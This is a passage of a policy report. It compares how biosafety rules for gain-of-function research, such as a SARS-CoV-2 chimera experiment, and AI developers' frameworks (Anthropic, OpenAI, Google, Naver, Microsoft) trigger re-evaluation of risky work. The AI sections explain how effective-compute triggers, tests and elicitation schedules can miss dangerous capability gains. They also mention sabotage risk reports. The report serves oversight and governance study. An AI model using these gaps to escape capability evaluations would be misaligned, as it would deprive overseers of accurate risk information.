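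Whether the chimera had gained a function depends on the strain used for comparison. It was less lethal to these mice than the early strain but far more lethal than Omicron. Critics worried that it could both evade immunity like Omicron and cause disease closer in severity to the early strain. The mouse figures exaggerate the danger to people, because the early strain kills all of these mice but only a small fraction of infected humans.

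The committee's approval proved fairly sound on containment. The early strain already called for Level 3, and its milder derivative gave little reason to go higher. The project's funding source would not have exempted it from committee review, either. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* states that the Guidelines apply to every such project at an institution that NIH supports for this kind of research, including projects that NIH does not fund.

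Federal policy on risky research had narrower limits. The 2014 policy on dual-use research (research that can be used for good or harm) covered 15 named agents and toxins, which did not include SARS-CoV-2. The 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens applied only to research that the health department was considering funding, and only if reviewers could reasonably anticipate an enhanced pathogen. The university therefore had a serious argument that it did not have to report the work to the funder. But a funder can hardly decide whether research needs more oversight if it learns of the research from a preprint.

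NIH's draft would make the forecast for such a chimera more cautious. For organisms with sequences from several sources, investigators and committees would first assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host, then consider whether the sequences might reinforce each other's effects. A committee applying this rule to the Boston proposal would have assumed that the new virus might combine Omicron's immune escape with the severity of the early strain. The 80 percent result would then have been within the expected range, and the committee would not have needed a separate trigger for another review.

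### What replaced the 2024 policy

The government published a broader policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens in May 2024. It required investigators to keep assessing their work throughout a project, and institutions to review risk-reduction plans at least once a year. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

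The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a wider host range, and that could seriously harm society. The word "achieves" matters for re-evaluation because it covers projects that produce such an outcome even if the investigator neither wanted nor expected it. Research that could produce such an outcome may receive federal money only if a new independent review body recommends it.

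Duties after approval depend on how risky the government already considers a project. If the independent body has reviewed it, a review committee at the institution must evaluate it at least annually. The investigator must stop and notify the institution and the funder if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. "Context" usefully covers changes outside the laboratory, such as fading immunity. The policy does not require annual evaluation of federally funded projects that the body has not reviewed. Their investigators must assess them continuously, halt work if a project may have entered the potential category, analyse the risks and benefits with the institution's committee, and inform the funder.

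If work in either kind of project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This duty largely fills the gap that the NIH Guidelines leave for unexpected results, but only for the most serious results in federally funded research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must review the policy itself at least every four years.

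A university that paid for the Boston experiment today would have to evaluate it against these definitions, because an institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must apply them to all its research in that field. If the university judged the work to be potential dangerous gain-of-function research, it would have to tell its main federal funder in an annual report. The funder might not find out for up to a year, but it would no longer have to learn of the work from the preprint. The policy does not specify which parent of a chimera counts as the baseline, so the two sides could have much the same argument again.

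Much of this system does not exist yet. Under the policy, funding agencies have until 18 October 2026 to create the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees and appoint the official whom investigators must notify. In early October 2026, an investigator with an alarming result may have a duty to report it to an official whom the university has not yet appointed. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues the pause on projects flagged as potentially dangerous under NIH's notices of May and June 2025. The NIH Guidelines also remain in force. Comments on their proposed replacement close on 19 October, and the replacement would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

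### When the investigator is the trigger

Nearly all of these event triggers depend on the investigator, who may lose months of work by reporting. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes much of the July policy and notes that it makes investigators responsible, since they know the work. There are good reasons for this. A committee that meets monthly cannot follow every experiment, while the people in the laboratory see results as they appear and would be the first to catch an infection.

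The penalties are meant to outweigh the disruption that reporting causes. An investigator who fails to recognise and report unanticipated dangerous research can lose federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Suppose that reporting a result would halt a project for six months, and that concealing it would bring a five-year ban if the government found out. Counting only lost research time, the investigator does better by reporting if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. If the result instead puts the project in the prohibited category with three years still to run, reporting ends the project, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 60 percent. On this crude model, the incentive to report is weakest for the most dangerous results. The model leaves out conscience, reputation and fear of infection, which all favour reporting. Most scientists presumably don't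 reason this way, but a rule designed for the exceptions should not rely on those other motives.

The chance of discovery is hard to estimate. The independent body may audit up to 25 percent of investigators' statements that their proposals raise no concern. Investigators make these statements before the work begins, so an audit can expose a bad forecast more easily than a result that appeared two years later. Colleagues may be a better check than audits. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns institutions that false certifications could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. That law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share the money recovered, so a junior researcher who saw a concealed result would have a legal way to reveal it and a financial reason to do so.

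None of this helps if the investigator honestly fails to notice the hazard. The laboratory may have no animals to fall ill, or the investigator may see an odd result and blame a bad batch of mice. Severe penalties could make such explanations more tempting. For minor problems, NIH's draft instead proposes a national centre where institutions could report near misses confidentially. NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless an infection or an environmental release had occurred. This protection would make people more willing to report, but it covers procedural problems and near misses, and NIH does not clearly extend it to experiments with more hazardous results than expected.

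Scheduled renewal is meant to catch changes the investigator has not reported, but it relies on a form that the same investigator fills in. If the form repeats the old description of the virus, the committee will probably approve the work again. Inspections by a biosafety officer depend less on the investigator, but an officer can spot a broken cabinet or an unapproved cage of mice much more easily than a mutation.

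How often investigators fail to report changes to approved work is largely unknown. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014), a revision of a checklist first offered in 2009, helps institutions check whether their procedures comply with the Guidelines, but a committee cannot count changes that nobody reported to it. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of committee meetings online, so outsiders could now count the amendments each committee handles and compare similar institutions. A university with hundreds of projects and hardly any amendments would deserve a closer look, though the comparison would be suggestive at best, because some laboratories change their plans less than others.

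Committees could reduce reliance on judgement by deciding in advance which results should stop the work. NIH's draft lets a committee attach conditions to an approval. For example, the committee could require a laboratory to infect some animals with the unmodified parent virus and others with the altered one, and to stop if the altered virus makes animals noticeably sicker than the parent does. The investigator would still have to report the result, but could no longer argue that it was too ambiguous to mention. Such a condition requires extra animals and money, and it works only for the properties the committee thought to measure.

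## How does an effective-compute trigger work, and which gains does it miss?

An institutional biosafety committee usually learns that approved work has become more hazardous from an investigator who notices the problem and reports it. Several AI developers tried to rely less on people noticing by tying re-evaluation to effective compute, a number they could track during training. In 2023 and 2024, four companies chose multiples of effective compute between two and six as triggers, none of which seems to be in force today. Effective compute is a fairly good measure of larger training runs and of better methods of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It captures much less of what developers and users do with the model afterwards.

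### How a developer calculates effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. On its own it is a poor guide to ability, because researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, and a new model can match an older one with far fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic-efficiency factor

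The factor is how many times as much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. A factor of 3 means they would have needed three times as much.

The developer has to estimate this factor, usually from a scaling curve. It trains a series of models of increasing size with one fixed set of methods and measures how well each performs. A common measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text. Loss falls quite regularly as compute grows, so the developer can fit a curve through the results. It then trains a new model with new methods and measures its loss on the same text. The new model's effective compute is the compute the old methods would have needed to reach that loss, which the developer reads off the curve. Dividing this by the compute actually used to train the new model gives the factor.

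Suppose a developer has fully tested Model A, and then trains Model B with twice the compute, cleaner data and a better design. The developer looks only at the part of the loss, or prediction error, that further training could remove, because some loss will always remain when predicting text. With Model A's data and design, this part shrinks by 10 percent each time compute doubles.

| Invented model | Training compute (Model A = 1) | Removable loss |
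|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.500 |
| Old methods, larger run | 2 | 0.450 |
| Old methods, larger run | 4 | 0.405 |
| Old methods, larger run | 8 | 0.365 |
| Model B, new methods | 2 | 0.400 |

Model B does slightly better than the old methods would have done with four times the compute of Model A. To find the multiple, the developer solves 0.500 × 0.9^d = 0.400 for the number of doublings, d, and gets about 2.1 doublings, or 4.3 times the effective compute of Model A. Model B used only twice the training compute of Model A, so the algorithmic-efficiency factor is about 2.2. Together, the two factors take Model B past a fourfold trigger.

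Scaling curves are fairly flat, so a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in effective compute. In the same example, if the developer had measured Model B's removable loss as 0.410 instead of 0.400, its effective compute would have been 3.7 times Model A's, and the trigger would not have fired. The choice of test text can easily change the measured loss by 0.010.

Developers have also defined effective compute differently. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described it as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning, and suggested tracking it through a measure such as loss. By 2025, Anthropic defined an increase by its effect on relevant tasks. It planned to track performance during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. It also called the method an open research question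 and said it might replace the metric.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first issued in 2024, used scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in one figure. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in this figure would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. If both grow at the same rate, six times the compute allows a model about 2.45 times as large (the square root of six), which is close to the upper end of Google's estimate. If better algorithms supply part of the sixfold increase, the model needs to grow less.

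### The multiples that developers chose

| Framework | When the developer planned to re-evaluate | What happened to the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | Stayed in later versions until 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | After more than 2x in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough | OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 |
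| Google, 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | The timing rules in version 3.0 give no multiple |
| Naver, 2024 | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | The July 2026 framework does not contain it |

A developer tests more often if the trigger is set at a smaller multiple. While effective compute grows a hundredfold, a twofold trigger fires six times, a fourfold trigger three times and a sixfold trigger twice. The comparison is approximate because each company would have calculated effective compute in its own way.

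OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the smallest multiple, a twofold increase in effective compute, but relied on it least. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, and gave the twofold increase and an algorithmic breakthrough as examples. A model whose effective compute had grown by less than twofold could therefore still need testing. However, an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because the company also decided which changes were trivial.

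Naver's rule is the hardest to interpret. NAVER (2024) referred to a sixfold increase in performance, but a model that already scores 20 percent on a test cannot raise its score sixfold. The company added that the amount of compute could serve as an indicator, because larger systems usually perform better. It probably meant something close to Google's sixfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic's fourfold multiple lasted longest, in a policy that the company replaced with a comprehensive rewrite on 24 February 2026. OpenAI dropped its multiple in its framework of 15 April 2025, which instead bases evaluations on planned releases and significant changes to a model or its use. Google's later rule, as quoted by METR, requires a new assessment if an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Naver now organises its framework around services, reasoning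 that one service may combine several models and that the same model can carry different risks in different services (NAVER, 2026). The new framework does not expressly withdraw the sixfold rule, but it has no such trigger and no quarterly cycle. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, described the change as a move away from a single standard centred on performance.

### The "notably more capable" test

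The most precise version of the trigger was in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment, to decide whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, the full set of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

1. It performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as an increase of at least fourfold in effective compute.
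2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing and inherited the existing classification, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

Measuring the increase from the last fully tested model was sensible because it prevents a company from avoiding the test indefinitely by dividing a large improvement into small releases. Suppose a developer releases three models in five months, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. If each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, no release comes near a fourfold increase. Compared with the last fully tested model, the multiples are 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9, so the third release triggers a comprehensive assessment.

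Once a model met the trigger, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Evaluators had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm and test whether the model had the necessary skills, using versions without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. A model could keep its classification only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group.

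If a model was just below a capability threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also shorten the interval by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This corrects a weakness of a fixed multiple, which allows the same proportional growth whether a model is far below a threshold or just below it.

By early 2026, Anthropic's difficulty had shifted from deciding when to test to interpreting the results. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised, from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly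 exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. That promise was an event trigger with no effective-compute multiple. Close to a threshold, even a small improvement could change the classification, so exempting small improvements from testing becomes hard to defend.

### The sixfold safety buffer

A developer that tests only at intervals may train a model past a dangerous level between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic designed the tests in its 2023 policy to give a warning before a model reached the real threshold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which was larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

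Suppose the warning tests first detect a problem at an effective compute of 10 units, and the real danger begins at 60. In the worst case, the developer tests a model at 9.9 units, just before a warning would appear, and tests again at four times that level, 39.6 units. The second round gives a warning, and effective compute could still grow by about half before reaching 60, so evaluators have time to finish their work while training continues. But if the danger actually begins at 30 units, only three times the warning level, the model passes that point before the second round of tests.

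Google left itself a smaller margin. It planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and wanted to be confident that its early-warning tests would be triggered before a model was within a sixfold increase of a threshold. In the example, its second test would come at 59.4 units. This should produce a warning just in time, but it does not guarantee any margin for training that continues during the evaluation.

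Within a year, Anthropic found that it could not reliably establish the sixfold buffer. In an October 2024 review, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to provide the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the immediate risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

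A buffer is hard to verify because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. To show that a warning test leaves a sixfold buffer, a developer would have to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do. It can check the pattern on smaller models, but this helps only if the pattern continues at larger scale. Biosafety officials have an advantage here, as Anthropic noted in 2023, because the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, whereas Anthropic's higher safety levels described systems that nobody had yet built.

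A regular improvement in loss does not guarantee a regular improvement in a dangerous skill. If a cyberattack requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 12 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in about 36 percent. The rate of successful attacks roughly triples, but a warning test that measured single steps would show a gain of only 5 percentage points.

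Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also act if a model passed the next safety level during training despite the buffer. It would immediately restrict access to the model's weights and decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Anthropic expected that higher levels might need a larger buffer or a test at every doubling of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, testing at every doubling would leave room for roughly another threefold increase after a warning, even in the worst case.

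### Gains that effective compute misses or records badly

The gains that an effective-compute trigger misses depend on how the developer estimates effective compute. Loss measured during pretraining gives an early estimate but reflects only what the model has learned by then. Tests of the finished model cover more, but they measure only what it can do with the tools and computation that the evaluators use.

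| Source of the gain | Training compute alone | Effective compute from pretraining loss | Effective compute from tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | Missed | Recorded | Recorded |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Recorded only as extra compute | Missed | Recorded if the tests cover the skills trained |
| More computation at the time of use | Missed | Missed | Recorded if evaluators allow as much computation as users do |
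| New tools | Missed | Missed | Recorded if evaluators have the tools |
| Distillation | Understated if the developer leaves out the larger model's compute | Recorded in part | Recorded on the skills tested |
| An abrupt gain in one domain | Missed | Usually missed | May disappear in an average |

The most important gains that an effective-compute trigger now misses come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets a model attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and rewards the attempts that succeed. The model learns to complete tasks, which need not make it better at predicting text, so its loss may barely change. Under its original policy, Anthropic treated work after pretraining as a small addition and classified a model by what it could do immediately or with extra techniques costing less than 1 percent of its training. When a developer spends much more than that on reinforcement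 learning, the figure from pretraining describes only the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. If the estimate is right, a trigger based on training compute alone would not have fired for GPT-5 if it required any increase over GPT-4.5. The example is weaker evidence against effective-compute triggers, because a developer that tested the finished GPT-5 on relevant tasks could have found a large increase in ability and attributed it to a high algorithmic-efficiency factor. A developer that estimated the factor from pretraining loss might well have missed the increase. OpenAI did not depend on either method by then, because its April 2025 framework already covered every frontier model it planned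 to release.

More computation at the time of use can raise a model's ability after training has ended. A user can let the model reason for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5 percent of attempts, and the user can check automatically whether an attack works. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The model's training compute has not changed. Evaluators can try to allow for this, but they have to choose how much computation to test with, and a later user may have more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, lists computation at the time of use separately from training compute among the possible triggers for a lighter evaluation.

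In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not used even straightforward techniques such as best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several answers, or chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

New tools cause a similar problem, as in the earlier example of a model that could complete certain attacks only with software from outside programmers. Anthropic put better prompting and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps) under the second condition of its 2025 test. It used a period of six calendar months for these methods because it had no metric for their effect. A scaffold that produced a large gain in its second month would therefore not have met either condition by itself.

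OpenAI described such a case in a 2023 example scenario. Staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and revise their forecasts to predict that the next model will reach the critical level for cybersecurity when it finishes training, within six months. They request an urgent review, and the company holds back further development until it has suitable safeguards. The review starts because the staff recognise what their discovery means, without any change to the planned training compute.

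The problem with distillation is often how compute is counted. A distilled model may acquire much of the ability of the larger model it imitates, for a fraction of the compute. If the developer counts only the compute used to train the small model, the result looks like a very large gain in efficiency. Tests on relevant tasks will detect the gain, but a single score can still mislead, because the small model may be strong on the subjects it learned from the large model and weak elsewhere. A company that distils a model it has already assessed can use that assessment as an upper estimate of the small model's ability, but a company that trains on another developer's model may have no such assessment.

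Finally, a single figure can hide an abrupt gain in one domain. Suppose a developer gives coding three quarters of the weight and biology one quarter. A new model's coding ability improves as much as it normally would with one doubling of compute, and its biological ability as much as it would with four. The weighted average is 1.75 doublings, or an increase of about 3.4 times. This is below the fourfold trigger, although the gain in biology alone is equivalent to a sixteenfold increase. A developer could avoid this problem by calculating a separate figure for each domain and testing when any one of them reaches the threshold. OpenAI applied the same principle in 2023 when it made safeguards depend on any single risk category becoming more severe, because abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

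### The case for compute as an early warning

The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that a developer knows much of the figure before the model is finished, because it chooses how many chips to use and for how long. It can therefore predict when a training run will cross a given multiple of an earlier model's compute. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run with ten times the training compute of its last fully tested model. At a steady rate, the run reaches four times the old compute on day 40. If new methods have doubled efficiency, it reaches four times the old effective compute on day 20. The developer can schedule an evaluation for that day, long before anybody uses the model.

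Early testing matters because a model can be dangerous before release. Somebody could steal its weights, or it could cause harm while employees use it internally. OpenAI also pointed out that some safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to put in place. An evaluation that starts only when the company is preparing a release may not leave enough time for them. Anthropic told the UK AI Safety Summit that its policy placed tests at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve. Its 2023 policy required a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

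Anthropic later used the same figure to decide when to pause training. Under the 2025 policy, if a model required stronger security than was in place, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater capability. It would monitor the new model during pretraining, when tests of a finished model are not yet possible, and pause once its effective compute equalled that of the existing model.

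Anthropic warned that a model tested in the middle of training may not yet have gone through important stages of fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise in proportion to compute during the run. A reassuring result on day 40 is therefore weaker evidence about the final model than the same result on day 100. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because much of the improvement may come after the stage when compute is the clearest warning sign.

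Compute, like the sequence test for Newcastle disease virus, is better evidence that a review is needed than that one can be skipped. If a run uses four times the compute of the last fully tested model and its methods are at least as good, its effective compute has risen at least fourfold, and the developer has good reason to test it. A smaller run is not equally good evidence that testing is unnecessary. Anthropic used its 2025 test to decide both when to assess a model and when to skip an assessment. Skipping one was safe only if the six-month condition or the Responsible Scaling Officer caught whatever the fourfold condition had missed.

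## Why do AI frameworks also count elapsed time and elicitation progress?

An effective-compute trigger can easily miss gains from better elicitation. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore had a second condition, which a model met once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it could not measure the improvement itself. Microsoft chose the same interval for the same purpose.

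### How a finished model becomes more capable

A model's weights determine how it responds to a given input. Users can, without changing the weights, improve the input they give the model, what they do with its output and how often they run it.

Suppose a user asks a model to find the flaw in a long program, and it immediately gives a wrong answer. The user might then prompt it to work through the program line by line. Each reasoning step the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can build on intermediate results. A tool that runs the program can show where it crashes, so the model doesn't have to infer this from the code. A scaffold can divide the program among several copies of the model, record what each has tried, and have them try again. The user can also pay for a hundred answers and have a second model choose the best.

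All of this leaves the weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the user changes them slightly by training a copy of the model further, for example on solved problems of the same kind. The result is, strictly speaking, a new model, but the original's classification has to allow for it if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or if a thief could obtain the weights. Anthropic included headroom for both in its October 2024 policy but conceded that such future effects were very difficult to estimate.

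### What the gains are worth in training compute

Researchers report these improvements in units that are hard to compare. Ten percentage points on a mathematics test may represent a larger or smaller advance than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

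compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the model's training compute, and C′ is the training compute it would have needed to reach the same performance without the new technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improved performance as much as five times the training compute would have. The calculation resembles the one for effective compute but applies to improvements made after initial training.

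Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with a technique outperformed a larger model without it. One was Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. This method usually gives only a lower bound on the gain, and the size of the bound depends partly on which larger models other researchers had tested.

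| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
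| A scaffold for agents (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

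Most of the techniques in the survey gave a gain of more than 5, and some gave more than 20. A single technique could therefore improve performance on the tests used by more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's policy.

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.1 percent of that is $50,000. Few organisations could afford to train such a model, but thousands could afford to improve one they had access to. Others will therefore sometimes discover what a model can do before its developer does.

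The figures are a weaker guide to how capable a model becomes overall. More training compute helps with most tasks, whereas many of these techniques help with only a few, as the results for InstructGPT show. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates. They also could not say how much several techniques would achieve together, or how the gains would change as models grew.

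The figures are also old and do not carry over to current models. Developers now train models to follow instructions and reason step by step before releasing them, so adding those techniques afterwards would probably gain much less. Other methods have continued to improve models with little extra training. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often than ever as a result. METR warned in December 2025 that evaluators may significantly underestimate a model without a dedicated elicitation effort.

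### Why the frameworks fell back on the calendar

Anthropic could in principle have included these gains in effective compute, which it defined in October 2024 by performance on relevant tasks, and its policy linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues. But Anthropic wrote that it did "not yet have a metric" that would estimate the effect of better elicitation more precisely than calendar time, and that it was still researching one.

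The condition "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" is in practice a scheduled review, although it sounds like an event trigger based on an amount of progress that might accumulate quickly or slowly. It applies after six months even if researchers discover nothing useful, and no earlier if they make a year's progress in six weeks. When a model met the fourfold compute condition first, the six months presumably started again from that assessment, so the clause limited how long a model could go without reassessment if the compute trigger wasn't met.

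Elapsed time is a reasonable proxy for elicitation progress if that progress is steady, because a developer can then choose a testing interval in which models are unlikely to gain too much. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that progress is uneven. A technique that gives a 20-fold gain on some task becomes available the day somebody publishes it, which may be a week after the last test.

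According to the version of the clause that METR quoted in December 2025, Microsoft repeats its quick screening at least every six months to track advances in fine-tuning, tools and other methods applied after training. If evaluators give an unchanged model the same prompts and tools in August as in February, they will get roughly the same score, however much elicitation has improved in between. Microsoft commits to concerted elicitation in its evaluations, including fine-tuning, better prompts and setups with several agents. The screening can serve its stated purpose only if it includes the newest of these methods each time.

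A reassuring result merits an expiry date because failing to elicit a dangerous ability from a model shows only that the evaluators' methods were not enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could truly set an upper bound on what a generative model can do. OpenAI treats any single elicitation as a lower bound, even though it tests with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. A classification based on failed attempts therefore becomes less reliable as elicitation methods improve, unlike one based on a demonstrated ability.

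OpenAI drew a different conclusion from this than Anthropic and Microsoft did. It promised to monitor changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", with no fixed interval. This lets it respond at once to an important discovery, but it also leaves OpenAI with no deadline for responding.

### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required an evaluation every three months to monitor improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar methods. If Anthropic found that earlier testing had missed a deployed model's ability to pass the warning tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the sixfold safety buffer to make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases.

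A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month interval applied during a model's training or only afterwards. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic called the definition of the interval ambiguous and disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, as described in the previous section. The new policy clarified the interval and extended it to six months.

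According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic said that the longer interval would avoid rushed elicitation, and that the three extra days had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations.

This reason is credible. Anthropic warned in 2023 that serious evaluations might take a long time because they would probably require fine-tuning. If a comprehensive assessment takes about a month, as the 2024 policy envisaged, a team that does one every quarter spends a third of the year on assessments. That leaves less time to develop new tests, and a weak test can give false reassurance.

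The average detection lag can be used to estimate how much better tests must become to justify running them half as often. Suppose a dangerous gain in capability is equally likely to arise at any time between tests, and each later test has the same independent chance, p, of detecting it. If tests are T months apart, the average lag is T × (1/p − 1/2) months.

| Chance that one quarterly test detects the gain | Average detection lag | Chance that a six-monthly test would need for the same average |
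|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 months | 44% |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 80% |
| 67% | 3 months | 100% |
| 90% | 1.8 months | Impossible |

If quarterly tests already detect more than two thirds of dangerous gains, even perfect tests every six months would take longer on average to detect one. If quarterly tests detect only a quarter, moderately better tests are enough to make up for the longer interval. The chances of detecting a gain in successive tests are not independent, because evaluators who miss it for lack of a technique will keep missing it until they learn that technique. Repeating a poor test therefore helps less than the formula implies, and Anthropic's argument is strongest if its early tests were quite poor.

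Anthropic can be criticised for missing a deadline and then giving itself a longer one. It set the interval, overran it, judged the risk from the overrun to be minimal and wrote the replacement. A company with that much control can excuse any missed deadline by extending it. Under the university rule, a late renewal stops the research, and the investigator cannot extend the deadline. In Anthropic's favour, it reported the lapse itself, and outsiders would probably not have discovered that an internal test had finished three days late. But a three-day delay is a better reason for a short grace period than for an extra three months.

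The missing techniques do not clearly support the longer interval either. Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training, only a different prompt and perhaps ten times the computation, so a team could easily include it in a quarterly test. Its omission seems to have resulted more from lacking a checklist than from lacking time, and Anthropic's remedy was to start tracking such gaps. The omission could also have mattered a good deal, because Davidson and colleagues put the gain from this technique at more than ninefold on many tests, over twice the increase in effective compute that required a comprehensive assessment. A model that already reasoned step by step unprompted would have gained less.

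Critics also questioned whether six months was a real maximum. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called the new rule weaker than the original and objected that the policy specified the frequency of testing only as "routinely". He would have preferred a promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. In the comments, readers discussed whether a comprehensive assessment had to begin by the six-month mark. One agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months but complained that the wording made it harder to say what the company had committed to. On a literal reading, the lag could be six months, plus the wait for the preliminary assessment, plus about a month of testing.

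The longer interval also made evaluators rely more on their informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests. These forecasts now had to cover six months instead of three, and Anthropic described forecasting such improvements as an open research question.

On balance, Anthropic's reason justifies giving thorough tests more time, but not running every test less often. The company could have kept a quick quarterly test using the newest methods and added a thorough assessment every six months. Its 2023 policy already allowed evaluations in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and harder tests only for models that did well on it. OpenAI adopted a similar division in April 2025. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and checks the results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts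 to misuse the model. Anthropic's current policy, a different system of published risk reports, has an interval of three to six months.

### What a direct measure would need

A developer could measure elicitation progress directly by testing the same model weights on the same tasks every month with the newest elicitation methods. Any improvement beyond chance must then come from the methods. A true event trigger could require a comprehensive assessment whenever the improvement exceeded a set threshold.

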